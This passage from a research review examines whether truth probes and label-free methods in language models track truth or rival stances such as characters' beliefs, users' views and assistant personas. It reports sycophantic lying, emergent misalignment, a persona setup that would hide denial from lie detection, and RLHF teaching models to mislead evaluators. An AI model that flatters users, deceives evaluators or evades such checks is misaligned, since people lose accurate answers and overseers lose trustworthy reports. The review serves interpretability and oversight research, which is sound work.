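Probes for truth can also respond to statements that are true only in fiction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five types of truth, including scientific facts, definitions and events in novels. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, and an 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. A probe trained on facts therefore also tended to classify the statement that Frodo carried the ring to Mordor as true. One explanation is that the probes at both sizes found something closer to "correct in this context" than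 "true of the world".

### What characters in stories believe

Psychologists use false-belief tests to check whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. Researchers have adapted these tests for language models. In a typical story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) followed such stories with a belief, for example that the pitcher contains almond milk. They trained one set of probes to judge whether the belief is true in the story and another to judge whether the character holds it. The probes read the activations of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words.

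In Mistral-7B after assistant training, many heads across the layers encoded the facts. Most heads were at chance on the character's belief, but a few in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. The labels for the facts and the belief differ only when the character misses the swap. The belief is therefore the XOR of the facts and whether she missed the swap, and a model needs an extra direction to represent it linearly. In this model, the facts were easier to find than the character's belief, as Burns would have expected.

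The outputs were even more one-sided. Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B what the character believed and gave it two options. It was right 95% of the time when the belief was true and 33% when the belief was false, since it usually gave the facts instead. Pushing the activations toward "the character thinks so, but it is false" raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66% and lowered accuracy on true ones to 85%, so the model does use these representations. They list GPT-4's scores on the same benchmark as 99% for true beliefs and 98% for false ones, but GPT-4 differs from Mistral-7B in much more than scale.

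*Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), by Bortoletto and colleagues, compares Pythia and Llama-2 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Probes read other people's beliefs more accurately in larger models, and also after assistant training. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, a later paper by Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, reports that both effects are substantial and uses control tasks to rule out other explanations, such as probes exploiting accidental correlations in the stories.

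Farquhar and colleagues expected this trend, but two features of the experiments limit how far it supports them. First, the probes learned from correct labels for the character's belief, so the trend does not show how salient that belief is. Second, the stories tell the model what each character saw. A model that can track Noor's belief about the milk might not represent any character's belief when a prompt contains only a factual question.

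Representations of other people's beliefs also seem more fragile. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models represent the all-knowing view of a story fairly consistently across prompts, but irrelevant changes in wording affect how they represent the characters' beliefs. A fragile feature could still mislead a label-free method, but only on some prompts, so comparing answers across several wordings might expose it.

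### Agreement with a user

A model could also represent the beliefs of its user. Marks and Tegmark cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that assistants gave more false answers when the prompt contained the biography of a less educated user.

Ying and colleagues tested whether a truth probe can detect a model adopting a user's opinion. They asked models multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. For comparison, they used cases with the same question and biography but a different preferred answer, where the model kept its own answer.

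The table gives the AUROC of probes that had trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction.

| Llama model | Base model | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The larger model has nearly nine times as many parameters as the smaller one. Their scores were the same before assistant training, and the larger model scored three points higher afterward. Assistant training lowered the score by 12 points in the larger model and 15 in the smaller. A probe trained on the sycophantic answers themselves detected them almost perfectly in the larger model, so the information was present, but it lay mostly along a different direction from ordinary truth.

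A changed answer may not always be a lie, since an unsure model might reasonably defer to someone who claims a doctorate in the subject. Some of the low scores could therefore reflect changed estimates rather than hidden knowledge. The experiment shows that truth probes were not much better at detecting when a larger model repeats a user's view. It does not measure how often models of different sizes do so.

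### Why clearer truth can still lose ground

In the results so far, probes read truth more accurately as models grow, but this does not show that truth stays the most salient feature. A label-free method such as PCA responds to how much the activations vary along a direction compared with other directions, and this relative variation can fall for truth even as probe accuracy rises.

Suppose half of the texts in a dataset have some feature and half do not, and the average activations of the two groups are a distance d apart. Each group's average is then d/2 from the overall average, so the feature adds d²/4 to the variance. Doubling the distance quadruples that contribution.

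Suppose that in a small model the true and false texts are 2 units apart, and that a rival feature, such as whether a statement matches popular opinion, separates the same texts by 4 units. In a larger model, the distance is 4 units for truth and 10 for the rival feature. To calculate how accurate a probe could be, assume that texts in the same group are normally distributed along each direction with a standard deviation of 1.

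| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between true and false texts | 2 | 4 |
| Variance from truth | 1 | 4 |
| Best possible accuracy of a truth probe | 84% | 98% |
| Distance between the rival's two groups | 4 | 10 |
| Variance from the rival | 4 | 25 |
| Best possible accuracy of a probe for the rival | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Ratio of truth's variance to the rival's | 1 to 4 | 1 to 6.25 |

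Truth is much easier to read in the larger model, but its variance relative to the rival's has fallen from a quarter to less than a sixth. The accuracies make truth appear to be catching up, because the truth probe gained 14 points and the rival's probe gained 2. But accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and it hardly changes when two groups that already barely overlap move farther apart.

In this example, PCA would find the rival in both models, but with other numbers the result would change with scale. If the rival's distance grew from 1 to 6 while truth's still grew from 2 to 4, PCA would find truth in the smaller model (a variance of 1 against 0.25) and the rival in the larger one (4 against 9). If the rival's distance grew from 4 to 6 while truth's grew from 2 to 8, PCA would find the rival in the smaller model and truth in the larger one. Truth probes could improve with scale in all of these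 cases.

The measure that Bao and colleagues used to choose layers has the same limitation. It compares the variance between true and false statements with the variance within each group. In the example, the measure along the truth direction would rise from 1 to 4 regardless of how the competing feature changed. Bao and colleagues found a clear peak in this measure for Llama-3.1-8B, while for Llama-2-7B only the topic of Spanish translation had one. This is good evidence that truth became more distinct, but the measure doesn't compare truth with any competing feature.

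The PCA results of Marks and Tegmark are more informative, because they show which of two features the same direction represented at three sizes of one model family. At the largest size, it represented truth. Poulis and colleagues also compared two features directly, by their shares of the variance related to truth, but across layers rather than model sizes. In both studies, a consistency check would exclude the feature that was compared with truth.

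### Both trends in one family

The evidence on both trends is most nearly complete for LLaMA-2. Probes for truth transferred better at 13 and 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and Bortoletto and colleagues found that the beliefs of others were easier to decode from larger models in a set that included LLaMA-2. But the two results come from different texts and probes, and both mainly concern accuracy. None of these studies appears to have compared how much variance truth and another person's belief account for across several sizes of one family.

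The closest comparison uses the models' outputs instead of their activations. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) followed the Olmo2 and Pythia families through training and tested whether each model could identify the facts of a story, such as where an object was, and what a character mistakenly believed. Performance on false beliefs rose above chance relatively late, and only in models that were large enough and had trained for long enough. Accuracy on the facts generally rose earlier and remained higher.

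At the sizes tested, the models tracked the facts of the story better than the characters' mistaken beliefs, which supports the expectation that truth is easier to learn. The gap could still narrow as models grow, because the ability to track mistaken beliefs appears at larger sizes and may keep improving quickly after knowledge of the facts has little left to gain.

The larger models also did not cleanly separate the characters' views. One character in each story always knew the object's true location. When Rivière and colleagues asked about that character, Olmo2 13B's answers still depended on what the other character knew. They also depended on whether the question used a verb like "thinks", which does not imply that the belief is true. So a probe for the well-informed character's view could partly pick up the other character's mistaken belief.

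Two results described earlier suggest that truth becomes more salient as models scale. ICM came closer to the correct labels on TruthfulQA with the larger Llama model, and larger students copied fewer of their weak supervisors' errors. But neither experiment measured how salient the competing stance was at each size, so that stance could also have grown more salient without yet becoming more salient than truth.

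False-belief stories would be a convenient way to measure this. Each story can be labeled by the facts or by the character's belief, and researchers can make the two labels disagree in exactly half of the stories. They could run PCA and CCS on the same stories in every model size in a family, record which labels each method recovers, and compare the variance along the fact and belief directions. Because the text of these stories supplies the character's belief, a second version would need questions where popular opinion is wrong and the prompt doesn't mention anyone.

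## Conversation, personas and assistant training

Most elicitation experiments use base models, but the models people use have had assistant training. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample conversations. They then train it to give responses that people prefer, or that reward models trained to predict those preferences score highly. None of this changes the number of parameters, so a difference between a base model and its assistant version is not an effect of pretraining scale. Assistant training could make one stance the default, or it could add the assistant's own views to the stances the base model already represents.

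### Truth directions before and after

For plain facts, assistant training seems to leave the truth direction nearly unchanged. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning and as a finished assistant. They computed each version's truth direction by subtracting its average activation on false statements from its average on true ones, using simple statements about topics such as cities and inventors. The three directions were very similar. They then tested each direction as a probe, computing it from five topics and testing it on a sixth. The table shows the average of their accuracy figures over the six topics.

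| Version tested | Probe from the same version | Probe from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Finished assistant | 92.7% | 93.2% |

The base model's truth probe worked as well on the assistant as the assistant's own probe did, and Mistral-7B gave similar results. The same kind of comparison showed that the base model and the assistant represent refusal differently. Adding the assistant's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse all the harmless requests in a test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%.

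Assistant training may also add representations of facts. Du and colleagues ran a model on a false statement and replaced some of its activations with those from a true one, to see whether its answer changed to "true". Activations copied from the base model into the assistant nearly always changed the answer, but activations copied the other way often did not. Du and colleagues concluded that the assistant keeps the base model's representations of knowledge and develops new ones.

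These results provide little evidence about salience. The statements were uncontroversial, the probes learned from correct labels, and each prompt began with labeled examples of true and false statements, which made it clear that truth was the subject. The truth direction may also miss much of what an assistant does. In sycophancy tests by Ying and colleagues, probes trained on ordinary truths were worse at detecting agreement with a user after the model had gone through assistant training.

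### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* for why so much of the base model survives. They argue, as earlier accounts of models as simulators did, that pretraining teaches a model to play many characters, or personas. Assistant training then draws out and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant.

Part of their evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests may later say it wants to harm people. This doesn't happen when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the code is essentially the same. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what each example implies about the speaker. Someone who adds security holes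 without being asked is probably malicious, while someone who adds them on request is following instructions.

They also treat the Assistant as having beliefs, which need not include everything the model represents. They imagine a model that can play two personas, one who knows about events up to 2025 and one whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could switch to the second persona whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no persona lies, so a method that read the current speaker's beliefs would find that the speaker doesn't know about the Olympics, and Burns's test for a lying AI would not help.

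Assistant training probably does more than choose a character. Marks and colleagues cite research in which a small share of features, under 1% in one setting, existed only after assistant training. They also report that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the Assistant likes (heads) and one it dislikes (tails). The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Removing the chat format from a prompt may therefore not recover the base model's stance, though this test concerned preferences rather than factual beliefs.

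Marks and colleagues expect that much more assistant training would make models less like their base models. Developers scaled up this training substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming a worse guide to behavior. They leave the effect of model scale to further work.

### Manner or belief

A persona can compete with truth as the most salient consistent feature only if it has its own judgments about which statements are true. A rude tone, for example, is the same whether the answer is "yes" or "no", so a feature that tracks rudeness fails the consistency check.

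Much research on personas has measured manner. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when these directions form. They described a character with a trait and had the model write about what the character would do, then did the same for a character with the opposite trait. A judge model discarded incoherent or out-of-character text. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of text, and adding it to the model's activations as it writes should strengthen the trait.

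In published training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, working trait vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors could also steer the finished assistant. Further training refined them, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction, and 0 means at right angles). Later preference training weakened the evil and sycophantic traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found much the same pattern in Apertus-8B and concluded that assistant training adjusts traits that pretraining had already formed. The two models are similar in size, so the results don't show what happens as the number of parameters grows.

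The four traits they tested were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. Of these, sycophancy is closest to a stance on facts, but a sycophant's claims about what is true depend on what the user believes. The earlier work contains one hint of factual content. Marks and colleagues report that the evil vector breaks down into several features, one of which responds to conspiracy theories.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles in three assistant-trained models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They asked every role the same 240 questions, averaged the activations over each role's responses and applied PCA to the averages. The top component ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the default Assistant was close to the evaluator and consultant end. The components were nearly identical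 when they ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the assistant's responses. The most prominent distinction PCA found was therefore present before assistant training.

Averaging removes much of the variation that comes from the content of individual answers, so this does not show that the speaker's role stands out more than truth does. The components of this persona space accounted for 19–34% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat responses, which is a more useful figure. Measuring truth's share of the variance on the same responses would allow a comparison.

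The models also moved along this axis during conversations. They stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them on the nature of AI. Most of the questions used to build the map were about attitudes, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. The axis therefore measures who is speaking and how, not which facts the speaker accepts.

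### Facts that change with the role

Conversations can also change how a model represents facts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the 27-billion-parameter assistant version of Gemma 3. To train them, they made contrast pairs from yes/no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and read the activations at the answer.

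A probe trained on these questions alone reversed its classifications after a user declared "opposite day" and the model began giving wrong answers accordingly. The probe had apparently learned which answer was expected. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to the training set, keeping the labels factual, to find a direction that tracked factual truth even when the model answered incorrectly.

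They then replayed two conversations, written in advance, as though the model had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. To track the probe's verdicts, they used a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer)

If the probe gives the factual answer a score of 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 5. The margin for basic questions stayed positive throughout both conversations. For questions about the conversation's subject, it became negative, so the probe rated the false answers as factual. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

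| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra conversation is a clearer case than the one about consciousness, because the right answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. By its end, the probe was following a stance that matched the facts on basic questions and reversed them on chakras. The planted character who would not call anything a company had the same kind of stance. The direction that had tracked truth now tracked something closer to what the current role would assert. The experiment doesn't settle whether the truth about chakras was still readable along another direction, because Lampinen and colleagues trained their probes on basic questions.

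The role seemed to matter more than the content. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's outputs shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking. After a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, they barely changed. When Lampinen and colleagues extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers, the margin moved partway back.

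They also ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that scored at least 90% on basic questions with no conversation. After the conversations, these probes often did worse than chance even on basic questions, which the supervised probes still classified correctly. This is direct evidence that a role can make a label-free probe give wrong answers in an assistant-trained model. But CCS had searched for its direction outside the conversation. A search within the conversation might do better, or it might find a direction that tracks the role's stance from the start.

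The shifts were larger in larger models. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. If this is an effect of pretraining scale, it supports Farquhar and colleagues, because the bigger models' representations moved further toward a false stance along the direction that usually tracks truth. But all three models had assistant training, and Lampinen and colleagues did not compare them with their base models. They also note that the smallest model may simply be worse at using a long context.

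### How deeply a role changes the model

Another role-play study seems to contradict this one. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant-trained model, play 15 historical figures, such as Charles Darwin. For each figure, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed (for Darwin, that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light) and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They scored statements with truth probes, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

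Describing the persona in the prompt changed what the model said but had little effect on these scores. Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in the persona's voice. Character training, a more thorough procedure, trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the persona's outlook over its usual ones, and then trains it on self-descriptions in the persona's voice. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a model on harmful medical advice. They then applied versions of Slocum and colleagues' tests of whether a model stands by a false claim when challenged and reasons from it.

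| Training | Shift toward "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in the persona's voice | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different statements, and its shift covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. Even so, the table shows that two models can stand by false claims about equally often while their truth probes shift by different amounts. A developer therefore can't tell from behavior alone how far a model's representation of truth has changed.

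After character training, the persona's beliefs also affected how the model treated true statements. The model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. Its truth direction also moved far from the original's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40, compared with 0.82 after the lighter fine-tuning. So the stability that Du and colleagues found in ordinary assistant training doesn't extend to every kind of training that shapes a character.

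Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the falsehoods a persona would have believed from those it would have rejected. The probe's direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. The model therefore seems to represent something like "people of that era believed this" separately from truth, as Farquhar and colleagues would expect. But the probe learned this feature from labels, and the experiment does not show whether a label-free method would pick it over truth.

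The contrast with Lampinen and colleagues may come from how each study set up the role. Playing Darwin is plainly acting a part, whereas in the chakra conversation the model speaks as itself and makes the false claims at length before anyone asks about them. That would fit the finding that an explicit fiction hardly changed the probes' readings. The position where the probe reads is a less likely explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results did not change significantly when they moved each statement from the user's message to the model's own reply. The two studies also used different model families, and neither tried the other's prompts.

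Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their main tests on Qwen 3 8B, where the shifts were smaller: +0.04 for light fine-tuning, +0.09 for character training and +0.15 for emergent misalignment. As with Gemma, the representation of truth was easier to move in the larger model. This comparison is weaker than the Gemma one because different developers trained the two models, using different text and different methods of turning them into assistants.

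### Whose view becomes the default

On an optimistic reading, assistant training makes the view of a well-informed, truthful character the default. This could help unsupervised elicitation, because a chat format, unlike plain text, identifies the speaker as the Assistant. If the Assistant's stance is true, a method that finds the current speaker's stance also finds the truth. This reading is consistent with the stability of the truth direction, and with the finding that models' handling of basic facts stayed stable during long conversations.

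The other reading is that the Assistant's view is one character's view, shaped by what evaluators approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides some of the evidence. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to earn a reward based on people's judgments. The paper compares an imperfect reward with one that a model could earn only by answering correctly or by writing programs that passed every test. With the second reward, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, these models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The paper concludes that the imperfect reward taught models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answer was wrong.

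This is good evidence that approval and correctness can diverge during training. It is weaker evidence about stances, because a model that persuades people of a false answer may still represent the true one. A model can also win approval through a confident style, without adopting evaluators' beliefs.

Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of their account in which fine-tuning works like updating on evidence about who is speaking. Under this version, a few mistaken approvals could matter a lot, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a base model assigns a 90% chance that the Assistant is a truthful character and a 10% chance that it shares the evaluators' misconceptions. When the evaluators are right, both characters give the approved answer, so the training example favors neither. When the evaluators approve a common error, suppose the second character always gives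 that answer and the truthful one gives it 5% of the time. Each such example multiplies the odds in favor of the second character by 20, so they rise from 1:9 to 20:9 after one example and 400:9 after two.

This multiplier could depend on the size of the base model. If a small model distinguishes the characters poorly, it might give the error a probability of 60% from the second character and 30% from the truthful one. Each example would then only double the odds, and the second character would become the more likely one after four examples instead of one. On this account, a larger base model would learn more from each mistaken approval and from each approved answer that corrects a popular error. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence, so the calculation indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

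To test the two readings, researchers would need questions that evaluators get wrong but whose true answers a supervised probe can read from the base model. They could run CCS or PCA on these questions in the base model and its assistant version. Recovered labels that moved toward the truth after assistant training would support the first reading, and labels that moved toward the evaluators' answers would support the second. If the labels depended mainly on the conversation before the question, as the Gemma results suggest they might, neither the truth nor the evaluators' answers would be a stable default.

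A stricter version would start from one base model and train two assistants, one rewarded for approval and one for correctness. A third could learn from coherence-based labels instead of human ones, like the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant described earlier. Repeating the comparison on several base models from one family, with the same assistant training for each, would measure the effect of pretraining scale. Varying the amount of assistant training on a single base model would measure the effect of that training. Researchers could create suitable questions by withholding information from the evaluators, for example by showing them only part of a document that contains the answer.
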